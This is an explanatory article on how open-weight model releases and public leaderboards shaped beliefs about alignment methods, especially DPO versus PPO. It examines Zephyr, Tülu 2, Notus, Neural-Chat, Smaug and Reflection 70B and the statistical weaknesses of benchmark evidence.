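# How open leaderboards and community fine-tunes shaped beliefs about alignment methods

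## Background on preference training and public leaderboards

A chat assistant starts as a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. This second stage is called alignment training or post-training, and there are several methods for it. Until 2023, few people outside large companies could try them. Then Meta and other companies released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Hobbyists, startups and university groups published many variants, and public leaderboards ranked them. Much of what people came to believe about alignment methods, above all about direct preference optimization (DPO), came from those releases and rankings rather than from controlled experiments.

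### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text. If asked a question, it may well reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. The standard solution comes from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to many of the roughly 13,000 prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

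It is often easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so the second step uses preference data. Each example has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better by a person or an AI. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking breaks down into many pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which is higher for answers the contractors would probably like.

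The third step is reinforcement learning. The assistant answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the SFT model it started from, because otherwise it can drift into odd text that the reward model overrates. The reward model and the reinforcement learning together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

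Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

### Why open groups wanted something cheaper than PPO

Outside the big laboratories, PPO was hard to get running. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, July 2023) lists the difficulties. A PPO run has to coordinate four models: the one in training, a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward is still to come. Results were sensitive to small changes in the settings, failed runs were expensive, and there was no open implementation to learn from. Memory was also a problem,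 and *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a workaround that keeps only the SFT model in memory in full and stores the other three as small sets of add-on weights.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI experiment on summarization and documented more than 20 implementation details that nobody had written down. For example, programmers commonly pad short answers to a uniform length with the same token that marks the end of an answer. The training code skips padding, so it also skips the end marker, and the model may never learn to stop writing.

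Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that most of the "aligned" open models of early 2023 had received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began with the goal that RLHF already pursues, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model (normally the SFT model). That problem has a known exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the answer's reward:

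$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here y is an answer to some given prompt, r(y) its reward, and β (beta) the strength of the penalty. The reference model gives the answer the probability p_ref(y), and the best possible model gives it p*(y). Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. It is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the model:

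$$r(y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log p^*(y) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr] + \beta \log Z$$

Rafailov and colleagues then used a standard assumption about preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers share a prompt, so both rewards contain the same Z term, and in the difference it cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to push down, that involves only probabilities any language model can supply:

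$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\bigr), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log p(y) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here p is the model being trained and p_ref is the frozen reference, so Δ(y) is how much training has changed the log-probability of answer y. The preferred ("chosen") answer is y_w, and the other ("rejected") answer is y_l. The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs in the data.

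Take one pair, with β at 0.1, the paper's default. The two models are identical when training begins, so both Δs are zero, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that some steps later, the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 2 relative to the reference model, making it about seven times as likely, and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 3, making it about a twentieth as likely. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Its sigmoid is 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. If the changes had gone the other way, with the rejected answer gaining, the margin would be −0.5, the loss would be 0.97, and this pair would have a larger effect on the next parameter update.

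The loss depends only on the margin. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 6, the margin is again 0.5 and the loss again 0.47, even though the model has become less likely to give the answer that people preferred. Lambert points to a training run in which the margin widened while the chosen answer's probability gradually fell.

DPO adds a few lines of code to an ordinary training program. It needs two models where PPO needs four, and a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once, in advance. The model generates no text during training, which saves computation but means that DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, while PPO trains on the model's own current output. The two methods have the same goal in theory, but it takes experiments to show whether they produce equally good models.

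### What the DPO paper tested

Rafailov and colleagues ran three experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the most tightly controlled experiment, GPT-2-large was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier providing the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO got more reward than PPO at any given distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

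The next test used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones that people had written, and preferred DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling setting. When human raters compared DPO and PPO summaries side by side, they chose DPO's in 58% of cases. GPT-4 judged the same match-up and picked DPO's 47% of the time when asked simply which summary was better, but 54% when also asked to value concision, so a one-line change to the prompt reversed the result. The group had found that GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and used the second prompt for its main results. That was a reasonable choice, since the verdicts from that prompt were closer overall to the human ones.

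The third experiment tested single-turn dialogue on the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. It is the closest to a chat assistant, but it had no working PPO model. The group tried a public one and could not get it to beat the untuned base model. As a stand-in, they sampled 128 answers to each question from the SFT-style model and used a reward model to pick the best. DPO did about as well or better, with a tiny fraction of the computation per answer.

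The paper showed that DPO works on small models and that it beat the PPO its authors could run. It could not establish how DPO would compare with a well-tuned PPO on a large chat model. The failure of the public PPO model is a reason for caution, because any method looks better against a weak baseline. The paper also did not win over the field on its own. Lambert (2024), in *Life after DPO*, counted more than four months between its release on May 29, 2023 and the first DPO models to attract notice, starting with Zephyr, a small chat model from Hugging Face.

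### Leaderboards, community fine-tunes and merged models

Developers who wanted to show that a new model was good had three kinds of public ranking to point to.

The simplest kind of leaderboard uses tests with fixed answers, which a program can mark. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, as described in *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), ranked open-weight models by their average score on six such tests, which covered school science, common sense, general knowledge and arithmetic, among other subjects. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching et al., 2023) reports its model's scores on the leaderboard but acknowledges that it did not measure conversation.

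Other rankings, such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, use a strong language model as a judge to score answers or pick the better of two. When the judge picks between answers, the result is usually a win rate, the share of comparisons in which it prefers a model's answer to a fixed opponent's. The case for trusting such judges rests largely on *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which reports that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with one another.

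On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one (*Replacing Judges with Juries*, 2024). The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

Many of the entries on these lists were community fine-tunes, which are open-weight models that someone other than the original developer has trained further and published. Stanford researchers released an early one, Alpaca, in March 2023. They had trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model.

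Model merging requires no training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines it as combining the parameters of several networks into one. In the simplest version, a developer averages the parameters of two fine-tunes of the same base model. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that does this on a laptop without a graphics card, and people have used it to make thousands of models. One merge in *Language Models are Super Mario* combines WildMarcoroni-Variant1-7B with WestSeverus-7B-DPO-v2. If the merged model scores well, the score alone doesn't show whether DPO contributed.

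### What else could explain a high rank

The same difficulty arises with models that are not merges. If a model trained with DPO reaches the top of a ranking, measuring how much of its rank is due to DPO would require an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient and keeps the rest the same. Someone would have to train the same base model on the same data, once with DPO and once with another method. A leaderboard doesn't provide that comparison, and at least five other factors could explain the model's rank.

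A fine-tune inherits most of its knowledge from its base model, though it can also lose some. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested 48 public fine-tunes of four open-weight models on 16 standard tests, and on average only 25% of them beat the model they started from. The tests did not use the conversation format that chat models expect, which may have lowered some fine-tunes' scores slightly. A high average on tests like these may mostly reflect a well-chosen starting model. Merging all twelve fine-tunes of a model by the simplest method gained about one point over the starting model, so a score can also rise without any new alignment training.

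A developer who adopts DPO usually also adopts a new preference dataset, often one labeled by a much stronger model, so any gain may come from the labels. Lambert judges in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the choice among DPO and its many variants matters far less than the initial model and the data.

If a judge favors long answers and a method produces them, the method's win rate goes up whether or not the answers have improved. GPT-4's preference for longer summaries of Reddit posts was an early sign of this.

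**Contamination** occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. The model then scores well on that test for reasons unrelated to its alignment method.

Developers train many versions of a model and publish the one that scores highest, but scores are partly luck, so the published score tends to be too high. If 20 runs are equally good and their test averages vary around the true value with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of them will score about 0.9 points too high on average. The problem remains even if every developer is honest and submits only one run, because the top entry on a leaderboard is also picked for its high score. Among a thousand equally good models with the same amount of noise, the top entry can be expected to score about 1.6 points above the average.

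## Model releases as case reports for DPO

Most of the early evidence that DPO made good chat models came from model releases, in which a company or research group published a model and usually described how it trained the model and how the model scored. Such a release is similar to a medical case report, in which a doctor describes one patient, the treatment and the outcome. A case report can establish that recovery is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that the treatment caused the recovery. Doctors also rarely write up the patients on whom the same treatment had no effect.

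### Vicuna and the imitation models

Open chat models had been through a similar episode with supervised fine-tuning a few months earlier. On March 30, 2023, LMSYS, a group of students and professors from UC Berkeley and four other universities, released Vicuna. They had fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, for about $300. The title of the release post, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), put the model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisk leading to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

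The 90% figure came from GPT-4's grades. The team used GPT-4 to generate test questions and picked 80 of them. For each question, GPT-4 compared Vicuna's answer with a rival's and gave each up to 10 points. Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4 gave fairly high grades to almost everything. LLaMA 13B, which had no chat training, scored 513 in its own comparison with Vicuna, which is 74% of ChatGPT's total. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer strictly higher than Vicuna's on 55% of the questions. LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers about coding and math.

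Announcements like this one led many people to believe that open models had nearly caught up. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that belief by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers then made blind comparisons between these models' answers and ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends.

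On three tests with fixed answers, covering general knowledge, factual questions and coding, however, training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations never improved the models and sometimes made them worse. LLaMA 13B got 20% of the factual questions right before the training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT got 31%.

The models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself did so 83% of the time when it answered again. Imitation training raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine learning technique in ChatGPT's usual format, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got all of it wrong. Crowd workers with little time and no expertise in the subject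 can easily miss such errors.

Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model helped much more than additional imitation data. Fine-tuning did raise LLaMA 13B's score on the factual test, from 20% to 27%, when they trained it on 6,000 synthetic questions made to resemble that test. So a fine-tune can improve on a particular test without improving in general if its training data resemble the test.

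However, the study had tested only supervised imitation. It noted that a stronger model could also supply feedback for preference training, which might work better. Zephyr's developers cited the study and did almost exactly that, using DPO.

### The Zephyr recipe

Zephyr-7B came out in October 2023. Tunstall and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, which they considered the best base model of its size, and trained it in two stages.

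The first stage was SFT on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Training on the whole set produced a model that made capitalization errors and tended to open answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization and filtered out the unhelpful conversations, leaving about 200,000.

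For the second stage, they took preference data from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models and GPT-4's ratings of those answers. They used the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, since always taking the worst would have made the pairs less varied and too easy to tell apart. They then ran DPO for three epochs (passes through the data) with β at 0.1. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, and the recipe needed no human labels. They aimed only at helpfulness and did not consider safety.

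The DPO stage used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, and this one was so low that it confused many practitioners. In *RLHF progress*, an article published soon afterwards in the newsletter Interconnects, Zephyr team member Nathan Lambert gives the usual default as 3 × 10⁻⁴, 600 times higher, and says he thinks the lower rate was a large part of what got DPO working. He also suspects that something about UltraFeedback helped. The DPO algorithm had been public since May, and what had changed by October was the base model, the preference data and the learning rate.

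The paper's main result was on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 160 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Zephyr scored 7.34, while Llama2-Chat-70B, then the best open-weight model trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. Llama2-Chat-70B was ten times larger than Zephyr, and Meta had trained it on a large and expensive collection of human feedback. Readers could easily conclude that DPO on cheap AI feedback had beaten RLHF.

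Other numbers in the same paper make that conclusion doubtful. Mistral-Instruct, Mistral's own supervised fine-tune of the same base model, scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, so Mistral 7B was already level with the 70-billion-parameter model without any preference training. WizardLM-70B, which also had only supervised fine-tuning, beat Zephyr with a score of 7.71. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model, Llama2-Chat-70B beat Zephyr by 92.66% to 90.60%, although that gap is small enough to be chance.

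Tunstall and colleagues also pointed out that Zephyr outperformed Xwin-LM-7B, one of the few open models trained with PPO on AI feedback, by 7.34 to 6.19. But Xwin-LM builds on Llama 2 rather than Mistral, and its developers used different data. Its 70-billion-parameter version reached 95.57% on AlpacaEval, well above Zephyr and roughly level with GPT-4, so someone could have used the same table to argue for PPO.

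### What Zephyr's ablation supports

Unlike most releases, Zephyr came with an ablation, in which the team fine-tuned Mistral 7B in four ways and tested each version. The table also includes the released model for comparison, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only, one epoch | 4.76 | 30.76% ± 1.63 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% ± 1.23 |
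| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.54% ± 1.44 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO, one epoch | 7.00 | 86.07% ± 1.22 |
| Released Zephyr: SFT on UltraChat, then DPO, three epochs | 7.34 | 90.60% ± 1.03 |

Tunstall and colleagues write that adding DPO to SFT gives "a large increase in both benchmarks". On AlpacaEval the increase is from 85.65% to 86.07%, or 0.42 points, which is between three and four questions out of 805. If the errors of the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

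$$\sqrt{1.23^2 + 1.22^2} \approx 1.73$$

The gain of 0.42 points is therefore about a quarter of one standard error, so one epoch of DPO had no measurable effect on this benchmark. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of nearly 4. Both models answered the same questions, so their errors are not quite independent and the comparison is somewhat more precise than the formula implies. But the two sets of results would need a correlation above 0.98 for the gain to reach two standard errors.

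The MT-Bench gain, from 6.64 to 7.00, is harder to judge because the paper gives no standard errors for it. In Interconnects, Lambert looks at how the MT-Bench score varied with the number of SFT and DPO epochs, and remarks that people often consider variations of that size noise.

The released model, trained with three epochs of DPO, has a win rate 4.95 points above the SFT model's. That gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions. It may still be somewhat inflated, because the team tried several combinations of SFT and DPO epochs and released the one that scored best. After the first epoch of DPO, the model could already tell every chosen answer in the training data from its rejected partner. This is normally a sign of overfitting, but more training still improved the benchmark scores. With more than one epoch of SFT, however, longer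 DPO training made the model worse.

The paper gives little attention to its most informative comparison. In the third row of the table, the team trained the model to imitate UltraFeedback's best answers. The paper says that this made no impact, but the win rate fell by 7 points, nearly four standard errors. The model that received DPO on the same dataset finished 7.5 points higher. So, at least with the settings used here, the benefit came from learning the contrast between good and worse answers, not merely from seeing good answers that GPT-4 had picked out.

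We can't tell from this whether DPO is better than PPO, because the team did not run PPO on the same model and data. GPT-4 also rated the training answers and graded the results, so a model trained to satisfy its preferences should score well. Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-4's bias toward models distilled from it, and toward long answers, as the main limitation of their study.

### Tülu 2 and Notus

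In November 2023 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit where Lambert also worked, released Tülu 2. It tested whether Zephyr's recipe would work on a much larger model. The team took the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned it on a different mix of instructions, and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's settings. They also used different training software.

The DPO run worked on the first attempt, and Lambert writes that this had never happened to him before in machine learning. The AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5 points in the first epoch, by another 4 in the second and very slightly in the third. The team released the three-epoch version "for mostly vibes reasons". The run had taken several weeks, and they had not yet had time for ablations.

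This replication is valuable because the base model, its size, the instruction data and the code were all different, so Zephyr's result was not a quirk of Mistral 7B or a bug in one program. But both projects used UltraFeedback and relied on GPT-4 for their main evaluations. Lambert himself wrote that this could count as "a hard-to-measure form of eval contamination". UltraFeedback also contained some questions from TruthfulQA, a public test on which both models did very well. DPO sharply lowered both models' scores on a multilingual question-answering test.

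Even basic scores could be misreported from one release to the next. Lambert gives Tülu 2's MT-Bench score as 7.89, but a comparison table published a few weeks after the release lists it as 6.29, below Zephyr's. A reader relying on that table could have concluded that DPO gets worse with scale.

The table is in Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the description page published with the model. Argilla, which makes data-labeling software, released Notus on December 1, 2023. While browsing UltraFeedback, its staff noticed answers that GPT-4 had given an overall rating of 10 out of 10 but a very negative written critique. They found hundreds of these contradictions, reported the bug, and estimated that about 2,000 examples had problems. Zephyr's team had used these faulty overall ratings to pick the chosen answers.

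UltraFeedback also has separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Argilla averaged those instead, which changed the top-ranked answer for about half of the prompts. It then repeated Zephyr's DPO stage with the new pairs, starting from the same SFT model and changing nothing else. This is close to a controlled experiment on the data, which is rare among public releases.

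Notus and Zephyr scored nearly the same. Notus got 91.42% on AlpacaEval and 7.30 on MT-Bench, while Zephyr got 90.60% and 7.34. Argilla announced that Notus surpassed both Zephyr and Claude 2, a commercial model from Anthropic. On AlpacaEval, its lead over Zephyr is about 0.6 standard errors, and its lead over Claude 2, which got 91.36%, is 0.06 percentage points, or about half a question.

Replacing half of the chosen answers made surprisingly little difference. Perhaps many of the switches were between answers of similar quality, so it hardly mattered which one the model learned to prefer. DPO may also have mostly picked up something that GPT-4's favorites share under either rating, such as their style. Or the benchmarks may have been too coarse to detect a real improvement. We can't tell which explanation is right from Argilla's numbers, but they do suggest that a small difference in score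 between two DPO models is very weak evidence about the quality of their preference labels.

Combining the ratings also involves a developer's values. *Helpful or Safe?*, a later study of UltraFeedback, points out that reducing four ratings to a single verdict requires choosing between helpfulness and safety whenever they conflict. A model trained on the result reflects that choice, whichever training method the developer uses.

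### Neural-Chat and Smaug

Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Notus made their case mainly with GPT-4's grades. Other developers pointed to the Open LLM Leaderboard and its fixed-answer tests.

Intel trained Neural-Chat in September and October 2023, also from Mistral 7B. It applied SFT on SlimOrca, a public dataset, then DPO on pairs that Intel published. The card for the first version, v3, reports that performance "improved significantly" on the leaderboard's average of seven tests, from 50.32 for Mistral 7B to 57.31. An updated version, described in Intel's *neural-chat-7b-v3-1*, reached 59.06.

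Nearly all of the first version's 7-point gain in average score came from a single test, DROP, whose questions require counting or sorting information in a paragraph of text. The DROP score rose from 6.14 to 50.43, which added 6.3 points to the average. Over the same training, the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 18.12 to 1.21.

DROP then turned out to have a scoring fault. Hugging Face's post *Open LLM Leaderboard* explains that the scoring program cut off every answer at the first period, which truncated decimals, and failed to recognize correct numbers followed by a line break. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, and Mistral 7B was among those that scored lower than they should have. Neural-Chat's large gain may therefore have come partly from a change in how it formatted its answers. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard.

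If we leave out DROP and average the other six tests, the first version's lead over Mistral 7B shrinks from 7.0 points to 0.8. The second version, which had recovered its math score, still leads by 4.0 points, but 2.9 of those come from TruthfulQA. Intel did not publish scores for the model after SFT and before DPO, so nobody can tell from the card how much DPO contributed. The OSAI Index, which catalogs how open AI models are, found that a post on the blogging site Medium was apparently the only scientific documentation of Neural-Chat.

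Smaug-72B had much better documentation. The startup Abacus.AI released it in February 2024, with a paper by Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues called *Smaug*. The paper deals with a real weakness of DPO, which is that the chosen answer can become less likely during training. Their variant, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty whenever this happens:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda \max(0,\, -\Delta(y_w))]\bigr)$$

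The new symbol, λ (lambda), sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 1 and the rejected one's by 6, which gave a margin of 0.5 under ordinary DPO. With λ at 5, the penalty cancels that margin and the loss stays at its starting value of 0.69. The model can now lower the loss much faster by making the chosen answer more likely again.

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues compared the two losses under equal conditions on smaller models, and this comparison is the paper's evidence about the method. The abstract, however, ends with a leaderboard result: Smaug-72B was the first open model to average more than 80% on the Open LLM Leaderboard. This record made the model well known, but it is hard to say how much DPO-Positive contributed to it. Abacus.AI had started from MoMo-72B, another company's fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen-72B, which had already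 been trained with DPO and was near the top of the leaderboard. The new preference pairs came partly from the training questions of ARC and HellaSwag, two of the six tests in the average. Using training questions is legitimate, but as the imitation study had shown with its factual questions, training on data that resemble a test can raise a model's score on that test without improving the model elsewhere.

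### UNA and Reflection 70B

Others could at least try Smaug's method from its paper. In December 2023 a developer known as fblgit released several models trained with a method called UNA. One of them, una-cybertron-7b, ranked first on the leaderboard among models of its size, and the developer used that rank to advertise it. According to the model card, it was trained with SFT, DPO and UNA. The developer described UNA there only as a formula and a technique for taming models, and wrote that code and a paper would follow when there was time.

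Anyone could download these models and check their scores. But without a description of the method, no one else could train the same model with and without UNA, and the developer did not publish such a comparison either.

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, as the best open model in the world. He credited its performance to "reflection tuning", which means training a model on synthetic examples so that it writes out its reasoning and corrects its mistakes before giving a final answer. Within days, independent testers, including the company Artificial Analysis, ran the published model and got clearly lower scores than Shumer had reported. Shumer first blamed a faulty upload. In October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had generated the training data, reported that a bug in his evaluation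 code had inflated the results on two math tests.

The idea was reasonable, and reasoning models later relied on long written reasoning in which they correct themselves. Even if the scores had been right, they would have been only weak evidence for the idea, and the failure of this release is no evidence against it. The episode does illustrate an advantage of open-weight releases, since outsiders could catch a false score within days because the parameters were public.

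### How the releases changed minds

The best testimony on DPO's spread comes from Lambert. His lecture slides from May 2024 include one headed "DPO works: Zephyr β", followed by one headed "DPO scales: Tulu 2". In his 2026 course, he says that these and other models from the fall of 2023 "opened the floodgates" of research on post-training. Lambert worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, so he is not neutral about their importance, but other developers' behavior supports his account. Argilla copied Zephyr's recipe within weeks and reported that it worked out of the box.

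At first, the enthusiasm for DPO came mostly from groups that worked in the open. In late 2023, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he knew of no commercial model trained with DPO, but knew of at least one company that had tried it and decided against it. Large developers adopted it later.

High scores cannot fully explain DPO's popularity, because models trained with reinforcement learning had high scores too. Xwin-LM-70B beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval in September 2023, a month before Zephyr. Starling-7B, which used reinforcement learning with a new preference dataset, scored 8.09 on MT-Bench in late 2023, against Zephyr's 7.34. Lambert's slides list Starling under the remark that plenty of models still showed reinforcement learning outperforming DPO. But Starling's developers had changed the data as well as the method, so its score was as weak a reason to prefer reinforcement learning as Zephyr's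 was to prefer DPO.

The more likely explanation is that DPO was easy to copy. Xwin-LM came without a paper or any training details, while Zephyr came with its code, data and settings, and a small team with the hardware could repeat its DPO stage in an afternoon. In his textbook, Lambert considers this lower barrier to entry the most important thing about DPO. When several groups with different models and software all get a method to work, one of them on the first try, their releases are good evidence that it is easy to use. Before Zephyr, the public record had suggested that PPO was hard to use.

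Releases can also refute a claim that something is impossible, because one success is enough, however the developer found it. Before October 2023, a sceptic could say that DPO only worked on small models and simple tasks. After Tülu 2, that claim could no longer be defended.

The releases offer much less evidence about which ingredient was responsible. Zephyr's team compared DPO with additional SFT, and Argilla compared two versions of the preference labels. Intel changed several things at once and published only the starting and final scores. None of the three compared DPO with another preference method on the same model and data. Failed runs are also missing from the record, because a team that tried DPO in the summer of 2023 with too high a learning rate and gave up would not have published a model card.

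Developers also chose how to test their own models. Hugging Face recalls in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that its RLHF team once found it nearly impossible to reproduce the scores of several published models. The scores came without code that others could run, and in most cases the developers had picked the prompts or test setup that suited their model best. So the team built the Open LLM Leaderboard, where every model would answer the same questions in the same order.

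## Average scores on fixed-answer tests

Anyone could submit a public model to the Open LLM Leaderboard, and Hugging Face ran the tests, which developers had previously run themselves, on spare capacity in its computing cluster. By June 2024, about a year after the launch, Hugging Face had evaluated more than 7,500 models, and over 2 million people had visited the site in ten months. But it was unclear what the average score measured, and whether a method such as DPO should change it.

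### How a model got its rank

The first version of Hugging Face's leaderboard averaged four tests. ARC has multiple-choice questions on grade-school science, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. In November 2023 Hugging Face added GSM8K, a set of math problems; Winogrande, a common-sense test; and DROP, which it soon withdrew. The remaining six tests made up the average until June 2024.

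On the multiple-choice tests, a model doesn't write an answer. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the scoring program reads these probabilities off. One way to score an option o, made up of n tokens, is to add up the log-probabilities of its tokens after the question q:

$$\log P(o \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(o_i \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1})$$

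The option with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's choice. Every extra token lowers the total, so some programs divide it by the number of tokens to avoid favoring short options. Suppose one option has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has eight tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The short option wins on totals, −2.8 to −4.1, but the long option wins per token, −0.51 to −0.69. The same model may therefore get the point under one rule and not the other.

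On GSM8K, the model wrote out a solution, and the program looked for the final number. The leaderboard ranked models by the plain mean of all their test scores. With six tests, a gain of six points on any one raised the average by one point.

### Which scores preference training could move

Preference training mostly changes which answers a model favors and teaches it few new facts. DPO should therefore have only a small effect on scores on ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande and MMLU, which depend mainly on what the base model learned. Chat training as a whole shifts such scores, but not in a consistent direction. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on MMLU, including four base models and their chat versions. The chat version scored 4.6 points higher than the base model for Llama 2 7B and 1.0 higher for Llama 2 13B, but 4.3 lower for Llama 2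 70B and 6.1 lower for Mistral 7B.

GSM8K is more sensitive to formatting, because a change in how a model lays out its solution can lower its score even if its arithmetic is as good as before. Of the six tests, only TruthfulQA measures something close to an aim of alignment training.

Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* recommends the leaderboard for finding the best base models and Chatbot Arena for finding the best chat models. Hugging Face did not present the leaderboard as a ranking of alignment methods. Its results table put chat models under a single label, "RLHF, DPO, IFT, ..." (IFT is instruction fine-tuning), without distinguishing the methods.

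### What TruthfulQA measures

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. One is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", and GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. A base model imitates its training text, so it can learn popular errors along with facts.

To build TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues first wrote questions and discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380. With its best prompt, GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues concluded that scaling alone was a less promising way to make models truthful than fine-tuning with a goal other than imitating web text. One would therefore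 hope to see TruthfulQA scores rise after fine-tuning with DPO.

In the main version of the test, people judge the answers that a model writes. The leaderboard used a cheaper multiple-choice version, which comes with a list of true and false reference answers for each question. The program computes the probability of each reference answer separately and takes the share that belongs to the true ones:

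$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{true}} P(a \mid q)}{\sum_{\text{true}} P(a \mid q) + \sum_{\text{false}} P(a \mid q)}$$

If the true answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and the false ones 0.03 and 0.04, the model scores 0.3 on that question. These probabilities may all be tiny, so the score can rise because of changes in the probabilities of sentences the model would almost never produce.

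Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as a true answer, so a model that always said this would be perfectly truthful by their definition but uninformative. They measured informativeness separately when people judged the answers, but the leaderboard's score did not account for it. Training that makes a model more evasive could therefore raise its score if it also makes noncommittal reference answers more likely.

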